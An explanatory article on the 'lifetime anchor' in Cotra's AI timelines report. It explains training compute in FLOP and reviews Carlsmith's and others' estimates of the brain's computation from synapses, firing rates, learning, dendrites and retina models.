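# How much computation a human brain performs by adulthood, as an estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI

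## The calculation and its units

The amount of computation a human brain performs by adulthood can be estimated as the brain's speed multiplied by the time a person takes to grow up. The best-known version uses 10^15 operations per second and a billion seconds, for a total of 10^24 operations. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used that total as one of six reference points for estimating the computation it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

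Ajeya Cotra wrote the report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Cotra released it as a draft and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but judged its central date, in the 2050s, to be about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, and little of it to the biological numbers. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation roughly 30% more effective every year, but later data put the gain nearer 200%.

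### FLOP, FLOP/s and the cost of training

A FLOP is one floating point operation, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The number of FLOP is the total amount of computation done, and FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, is the rate. Multiplying FLOP/s by a number of seconds gives FLOP, just as multiplying miles per hour by a number of hours gives miles. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, which makes them easy to confuse.

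Joe Carlsmith's 2020 Open Philanthropy report on the brain lists the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At those speeds, Fugaku would perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a single V100 would need more than 300 years. Because the total is the same in both cases, a count of FLOP is useful for comparing jobs that run on very different hardware.

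Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100, which means between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster. Much of the argument about brains and AI relies on comparisons this coarse, where an error of 20% or even a factor of two hardly matters.

Training an AI model is also different from running it. Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes examples in batches, and a procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, describes a network that learns to tell dogs from cats from a million labelled photographs, each of which shifts its parameters slightly towards giving the right answer.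 Nobody has to write down what distinguishes a cat from a dog, but the method needs many examples, and processing each one takes computation.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates it with a rule of thumb, multiplying the number of parameters by the number of data points and by a small number of operations per parameter. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about six operations per parameter per token.

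Running the finished model takes far less computation. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, as Cotra notes, so GPT-3 should need about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. Training it therefore took nearly a trillion times as much computation as producing one token. A developer trains the model once and can then copy it to any number of machines.

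AI depends on data and ideas as well as computation. The estimate measures computation partly because it has a standard unit and the other two do not. Another reason is historical. According to an illustrated guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research institute, researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once enough computing power was available.

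According to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra's report uses "transformative" for a single trained model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the course of history at least as much as industrialisation did. In economic terms, this means world growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Karnofsky uses the term more loosely, for AI that creates a qualitatively different future, and focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. The difference matters little for the arithmetic. The guide suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition.

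### The multiplication

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes an amount of computation close to what a child's brain performs while growing into an adult, after an adjustment. The thought behind it is that human-designed networks and training methods might turn out to be about as efficient as human learning. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about 1 billion seconds, or some 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Then:

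10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Multiplying operations per second by seconds gives a number of operations. A year of 365.25 days has 3.156 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^9 seconds is 31.7 years, which Cotra rounds to 32.

The age of 31.7 years comes from choosing a round one billion seconds and doesn't mark any particular change in the brain. The endpoint is also based on peak economic productivity, whereas a biologist might have chosen the end of growth or of some stage of maturation. This suits the purpose, since transformative AI would have to do the work of capable adults, but it sets "adulthood" later than in law or most of biology.

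Small changes to the start or end date make no difference at this level of precision. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a later discussion of the hypothesis, uses 30 years, which lowers the total by about 5%. In a footnote, Cotra considers starting the count at conception, because that is when the genetic code starts being turned into a brain, and concludes that this would not materially change the estimate. Nine more months, even at the full adult rate, would add a little over 2%.

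The billion seconds are calendar seconds counted from birth, and Cotra makes no deduction for sleep. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night does not reach a billion waking seconds until the age of about 47. Some estimates of human learning do count only time awake. *Do humans really learn from little data* does this, but it estimates the amount of data that reaches the brain rather than the number of operations the brain performs.

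The brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computer speed that would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. It can't be measured directly, because neurons do not add and multiply floating point numbers. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough. The lifetime figure is the work a computer would do if it ran at that speed for 32 years. It has only one digit in front of the exponent because the estimate is rough.

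Cotra compared the total with the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP, or a tenth of the lifetime figure. Training GPT-3 took about a third of the lifetime figure. By 2022, Google's language model PaLM had exceeded it, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI's guide. PaLM was not transformative, so 10^24 FLOP does not produce transformative AI with every training method.

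The product, about 10^24 FLOP, estimates only the computation a brain performs. Cotra never proposed it as a requirement for training AI, and put the median for AI about 1,000 times higher. The term "lifetime anchor" is therefore also used for larger numbers. Epoch AI's guide gives about 10^27 FLOP for the anchor, which appears to be the product after that adjustment, and about 10^28 FLOP as the median of Cotra's resulting distribution.

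### Why multiply by time

People compared computers with brains long before 2020, but they usually compared speeds. The roboticist Hans Moravec began doing so in the early 1970s, when he was trying to give a computer stereoscopic vision and found the machine far too slow. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that this conclusion went against the prevailing view in the field. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

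Moravec estimated the brain's speed, charted the falling price of computing, and used that trend to predict when a machine of that speed would become affordable. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a 2001 essay by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, uses the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's speed.

| Forecast | Brain speed, operations per second | When a machine would match it |
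|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Around 2023, for $1,000 |

The operations in the table are computer instructions or "calculations", which do not correspond exactly to FLOP, though the difference is minor at this level of precision. A more serious limitation is that the brain's speed does not show how much computation it would take to find a program equivalent to the brain. A computer that matched that speed could run such a program in real time, but only if someone already had it. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was already about 400 times faster than 10^15 FLOP/s, and no one could make it do what a person does. Carlsmith made the same reservation about his own estimate,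 calling the creation and training of such systems a substantial further challenge.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that machines would need training as well as fast hardware. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected that big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, would work through large training sets and that manufacturers would copy the results into each robot. He did not say how long those computers would have to run, so the total computation cannot be calculated. Kurzweil based his predicted dates on the price of computing speed, although he called hardware capacity a necessary but not sufficient condition for human levels of ability. He described spending years, and thousands of hours of recorded speech, on teaching one computer to recognise speech, after which any other machine could download the skill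 in seconds.

Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the time it takes to reach adulthood is an attempt to estimate the computation involved in learning. A person needs decades of experience before doing skilled work, and the brain computes throughout. The result is a total in FLOP, the same unit used for a training run, so the two can be compared. Cotra likens the brain's FLOP/s to the power an artefact draws while it operates, and the lifetime FLOP to the energy used to manufacture it. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated something like the brain's FLOP/s.

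A total also separates the amount of computation from the time it takes. A brain needs the full 32 years because it cannot run faster, whereas a developer with enough chips can perform the same number of operations in weeks. The multiplication does not show whether those operations would produce the same amount of learning.

Childhood is only one possible meaning of "training" the brain. The report's five other anchors are the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, about 10^41 FLOP; a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; and three versions of a brain-sized neural network, which differ in how long the model must run before it is clear whether a change has helped. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and was "quite skeptical" that it was the most appropriate of the six. It is probably a popular yardstick partly because the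 calculation is simple enough to check in a minute.

### Choices inside the product

The calculation is simple, but it depends on several decisions. The most consequential on the biological side is the choice of brain rate, because no instrument measures it and serious estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Any error in the rate changes the total by the same factor. If the true rate is 10^14 FLOP/s, the lifetime total is 10^23 FLOP.

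The age cutoff matters less. Ending the count at 18 would reduce the total by 43%, which is a small change for this estimate. The calculation also assumes that the brain computes at the same rate in a newborn, a ten-year-old and a thirty-year-old. Excluding eight hours of sleep a night would remove a third of the seconds, a modest effect like that of the cutoff. Whether to exclude sleep depends on what the sleeping brain is doing and what the total is meant to represent.

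The step from brains to AI is harder to estimate because it requires a judgement about how efficient machine training is compared with a growing child's learning, and neuroscience alone is not enough to make that judgement. Cotra uses a factor of 1,000, chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" in the report's words, which changes the answer much more than the choices about age and sleep combined.

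## Brain operations per second from synapses and firing rates

The brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is based on the analysis in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the rate. Three are based on artificial systems that copy part of the brain's work, the brain's energy use, or its internal communication. He gave most weight to the fourth, the mechanistic method, which involves counting how often synapses and neurons act and estimating how many FLOP it would take to model each action well enough.

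"Well enough" means that the model could perform the tasks a brain performs. Living cells are full of chemistry, and simulating all of it would take vastly more computation than anyone thinks the tasks need. Carlsmith cuts the problem down by looking only at signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. The total then has three parts:

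FLOP/s for the brain = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling covers what happens when a signal reaches a synapse, and what determines whether a neuron sends a signal of its own.

### Spikes at synapses

A neuron receives signals mostly on branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. The axon's endings meet other cells at synapses, junctions with a tiny gap. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The expected size of that change is the synaptic weight, roughly the counterpart of a parameter in an artificial network.

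The brain has about 100 billion neurons. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and Carlsmith uses a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith relies most on estimates based on energy use. Spikes take a lot of energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even with assumptions that all understated the energy each spike uses, Lennie got just 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also exaggerate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90%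 of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers may overlook them.

Carlsmith settles on an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The experts he spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He accepts that 10 is possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold, but Lennie's calculation would then have to be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Earlier writers did the same multiplication, and their answers differ mainly because they assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 operations per second, for example, comes from 10^14 connections at 200 calculations a second each. With Carlsmith's firing rates and one calculation per spike, the same connections would give only 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second.

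The last factor is the number of FLOP per spike, and the simplest estimate is one. If a spike matters only because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, a computer can model it with a single addition. It needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Most estimates of the information in a synaptic weight are around 5 bits or lower, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

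Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike only sometimes releases chemicals, and the channels those chemicals open take time to close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for that time course alone. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise it with little compute or leave it out. Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for possible omissions.

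| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Product, FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

Each value in the middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high values. The product of these middle values matches Carlsmith's median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the type of brain model he finds best supported. The low and high products differ by four orders of magnitude, two of which come from the FLOP per spike, which depends on a judgement about what a model can leave out.

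All three products rest on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must still be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem and sees no sign that the brain's work requires them. If he is wrong, his figures could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

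### Whether a neuron fires

Modelling the neurons themselves may take a significant amount of compute, even though synapses outnumber them by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. One of the experts, Barak Pearlmutter, thought the amount was negligible. But the estimate for synapses counts only the compute used when spikes arrive, which is rare. To work out when a neuron will reach its threshold, a simulation may have to update it a thousand times a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as the neuron fires. These frequent updates can offset the smaller number of neurons.

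The cost then depends on which model of a neuron is good enough. Carlsmith scales several of them up to 10^11 neurons:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time-step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple unit in many artificial networks | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 per ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, without dendrites | 120 per 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
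| Seven-layer artificial network | about 10^7 per ms | about 10^21 |
| Detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron | perhaps 10^10 per ms | perhaps 10^24 |

A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the flow of different ions through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations, but he argues that it can reproduce the same kinds of firing.

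One way to choose between neuron models is to test how well they predict the spikes of real neurons. When experimenters injected random currents into cells in a dish, a simple model with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of another type of neuron. Another threshold model predicted about 90% of the spiking of a neuron in a living animal's visual pathway. Even the lower scores are better than they look, because a real neuron does not respond identically when the same input is repeated.

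But these tests are narrow. Many used cells in a dish, and injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites. It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be, because nobody knows what task most neurons are helping to perform. Carlsmith compares this to human speech, where someone could predict a conversation's volume, common sounds and turn-taking quite well and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

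He concludes that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the brain's tasks require, and uses its 10^17 FLOP/s as his high figure for firing. His low figure, 10^13, is based on the ReLU, and he calls the Izhikevich model's 10^15 a decent default. This range happens to match the one for synapses, so adding the two at most doubles the total. Firing could also take less compute than this. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several time-steps and then calculate its output for the whole period at once.

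### The cost of learning

The calculation so far treats synaptic weights as fixed, but the lifetime figure is meant to measure the compute used in learning, which changes those weights. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers both standard signalling and learning. He includes learning because picking up a new task is itself something a brain can do.

Learning involves changes in the strength of synapses, in the electrical properties of neurons, and in the connections themselves. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain controls these changes, so Carlsmith considers how much compute some candidate rules would need. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly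 doubles the compute needed to run a network. Three of his experts favoured a figure of about that size. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not quickly overwrite old memories. Carlsmith estimates very loosely that it would multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

Some methods would need far more compute. Second-order gradient methods, which also use the curvature of the error, need a very large amount in large networks, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them.

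Many of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each such event took a great many FLOP to model, they would be too rare to matter next to 10^14 spikes a second. Energy use is weaker evidence of how much computation learning needs. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were roughly proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, because some processes that use little energy take a lot of computation to simulate.

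Carlsmith's best guess is that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the same as his estimate for transmission at the synapse. His highest values for the number of synapses, the firing rate and learning would give a total of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 10^17. But he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. If the variables involved in learning had to change every millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, each FLOP per update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also be adjusting its ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane, and there are far more of those than synapses.

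The lifetime figure therefore needs no separate factor for learning. A brain learns while it runs, rather than in a training phase after which its weights are fixed, so a rate that covers both can be multiplied by time. Leaving learning out would probably have been a small error anyway. Learning only tripled GPT-3's compute per token, and its training took so much compute because there were so many tokens. A lifetime's total is likewise large because a modest amount of compute per second adds up over a billion seconds.

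### Other signals in the brain

Neurons also communicate in ways the standard account leaves out. They release chemicals that spread through surrounding tissue, and some connect directly through electrical synapses. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also appear to process some information. In zebrafish, one type of glial cell accumulates evidence that the animal's actions are not working and then triggers a change in behaviour.

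Carlsmith accepts that some of these mechanisms matter, but doubts that they add much to the total. The diffusing chemicals are slow and tend to reach whole groups of cells. Neuropeptides are one kind, and by one estimate it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if they needed the same average compute per cell, they would no more than double the total. One study estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

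Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses. They are much rarer than chemical ones, but they pass signals continuously, and one expert suggested that a model should update them at every time-step. In that case, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to need little compute by comparison. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

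### Dendrites and detailed simulations

The best evidence that the brain performs more operations per second comes from dendrites. They can combine their inputs in complicated ways and even produce spikes of their own, while simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

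In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network to predict its output accurately. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, which suggests that these receptors account for most of the difficulty. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the usual central value.

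Beniaguev and colleagues regarded the size of their network as an upper limit, because a smaller one might do the same job. They also required it to predict individual spikes and the cell's voltage to the millisecond, and the brain may not depend on that much precision. Moreover, needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't show that the neuron can do the network's work, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. To test what a neuron can do, the team proposed teaching a single living one a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says that success on tasks thought to need very large networks would be very strong evidence for the higher estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

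Dario Amodei, then another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little compute. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each branch can process only the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and a non-linear operation takes 10. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one non-linear operation, or 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before passing on a result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so dendrites would multiply the total by about 11 at most.

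Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which compares dendrites with a model that uses one FLOP for every input at every time-step, whereas his own estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If a program had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 dendritic operations per neuron every millisecond, the compute required could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He still thinks a large increase is unlikely, since common models use far fewer dendritic units, but he says dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty about the compute needed to model firing.

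Estimates for detailed brain simulations are even higher. In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

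Simulating everything in a neuron would presumably be enough, but it may not be necessary. In one neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, the physics of the dendrites and cell body appears to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could perform those operations directly without simulating a dendrite.

Nobody can yet say how often such shortcuts exist. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes newer models that reproduce particular worm behaviours, and says it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The lack of such a simulation is weak evidence for a high brain rate, though,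 because computing speed is not the factor that limits worm simulations. The report describes brain models in general as severely short of data, and says the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are memory and the connections between chips.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They asked whether AI could do most human work for less than $25 an hour, and used the brain as their best guide to how much computation that would take. Multiplied by a billion seconds, their estimate gives a lifetime total of 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, which is 100,000 to a million times the usual figure.

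Dividing their estimate by 10^11 neurons gives 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s for each neuron. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute needed for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Carlsmith already thought was more than enough. So if the estimate is right about what the tasks require, the brain's performance must depend on a great deal of computation inside neurons or on some other process that takes a similar amount of compute. The seven-layer network is the main evidence Carlsmith found for anything on this scale, and he thought it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

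Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that AI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate, or roughly 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The bottom of that range falls inside Carlsmith's, so their views are closer than their headline numbers are. They also note that AI might need much less computing power than the brain, because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did.

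Much of this disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with simple models that have worked and want a reason to add detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that a simplification loses nothing important. Current experiments can rarely satisfy either group. Carlsmith thinks that being unable to rule out a high number isn't a reason to make it the best guess.

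### Redundancy, noise and cheaper hardware

The brain's unreliability is one reason to expect a lower number. At some synapses, a spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing any neurotransmitter. Where this would cause problems, the brain can add release sites to a synapse. These make the synapse more reliable without adding to what it computes, and a digital chip does not need that kind of backup.

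Noise also makes it less likely that the brain depends on the exact timing of every spike. In one large simulation, adding a single spike changed the firing pattern of the whole network within half a second, and a real brain keeps working despite constant disturbances of this kind. If average firing rates carry most of the information, a model can use longer time-steps and fewer operations. But some senses do rely on precise timing, which barn owls, for example, use to locate sounds. Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that noise might set an upper limit on the computation the brain needs, but he did not try to calculate one.

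Small circuits show signs of redundancy. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from a crustacean's stomach and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. This suggests that a model does not have to copy every biological value exactly. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, warned against concluding that the details are useless. They help the animal move smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do.

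A related argument is that neurons send and receive too little information to be doing much computation. The same seems to be true of whole people, whose movements convey perhaps 10 to 40 bits per second. But producing a small output from a small input can still take a lot of computation. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, and finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons are unlikely to be factoring large numbers, and Carlsmith thinks the argument may well be right, but nobody has turned it into an estimate of FLOP/s.

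The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most specific case for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asks how much computing power a human-level AI would need about three years after people learned how to build one, once they had made it more efficient. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound". That is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and he gives a 75% chance that one such PC would be enough.

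Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and changes the inputs. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, partly because neurons with thousands of synapses are mostly of one cortical type and aren't typical of the whole brain. He also prefers a firing rate near 0.1 per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows one FLOP for each spike, and cites a model in which some dendritic computation amounts to simple ANDs and ORs.

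He would then cut the result by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in a few steps or, far more slowly, by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In December 2025 he added the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but in the 1990s people had played the same games with imperfect emulators on 25-megahertz PCs.

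The PC needed for the perfect imitation was 120 times as fast, close to the factor of 100 by which Byrnes discounts the brain. But a games console can't show how much of a neuron is dispensable, and Byrnes says he gives no justification for the factor. His conclusion does not depend on it. Without the discount, his inputs still give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, in the lower part of Carlsmith's range.

One commenter on the post agreed with the estimate of 10^14 spikes at synapses per second but not with the conclusion about gaming PCs. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense calculations, in which every unit connects to every other. Connections in the cortex are at least ten times sparser than that. The card would have to process 10^15 connections, most of them empty, about 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. It would also run short of memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch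 stored numbers, so the commenter thought the work would take about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests, and that a good program would not have to copy the brain's wiring.

The commenter's 10^17 includes operations that present-day chips waste on empty connections. Carlsmith deliberately excludes such overheads, so the objection affects how much hardware one would have to buy more than it affects the brain rate. Byrnes's factor of 100 measures how much better a programmer could do, so it is weak evidence about the brain itself. Using it to lower the brain rate risks counting the same advantage twice when comparing AI training with human learning.

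Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more computation.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates have not converged on a new figure. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, mostly above Carlsmith's range. Its range matches 86 billion neurons firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, with each spike using 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. Neurons cannot fire faster than that because they need a short pause after each spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. A second calculation in the paper, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

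*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of how much computation a civilisation could carry out, uses 10^16 FLOP/s for the human brain and reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature. It attributes the spread to differences in what people count. Counting only spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and adding processing in dendrites, then the slower effects of glia and diffusing chemicals, raises the figure. Carlsmith also considered all of these but thought most would add little. The paper uses its number as a convenient unit for comparison and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

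*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to calculate how many digital minds the world's computers could run. It notes that one could instead count one FLOP for each time a neuron or connection could fire, or estimate the compute needed to model the brain cell by cell.

Better evidence would have to show which details of a neuron affect an animal's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to record activity, wiring and molecules in a single animal. Modellers could then find out which of those details a working simulation needs.

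## Brain operations per second from vision models, energy and communication

Counting synapses gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith checks against three other methods. The functional method starts from a machine that can do the job of one part of the brain and scales its FLOP/s up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's power supply to set an upper limit on its FLOP/s. The communication method infers the brain's computing speed from how fast it moves information.

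### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before it sends signals to the brain. Those signals leave through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Moravec treated each ganglion cell as reporting edges and movement in one patch of the visual field. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a computer needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. He assumed ten updates a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images:

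10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded that to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, so scaling up the retina estimate by these counts can give anything from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built differently, and preferred to count neurons.

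Moravec's estimate also leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, adapting to different light levels and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since tried to capture all of the retina's functions at once by training models to predict the ganglion cells' spikes. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the consistency of the retina's own responses. In 2017 Batty and colleagues used a different kind of network to predict the spikes of primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

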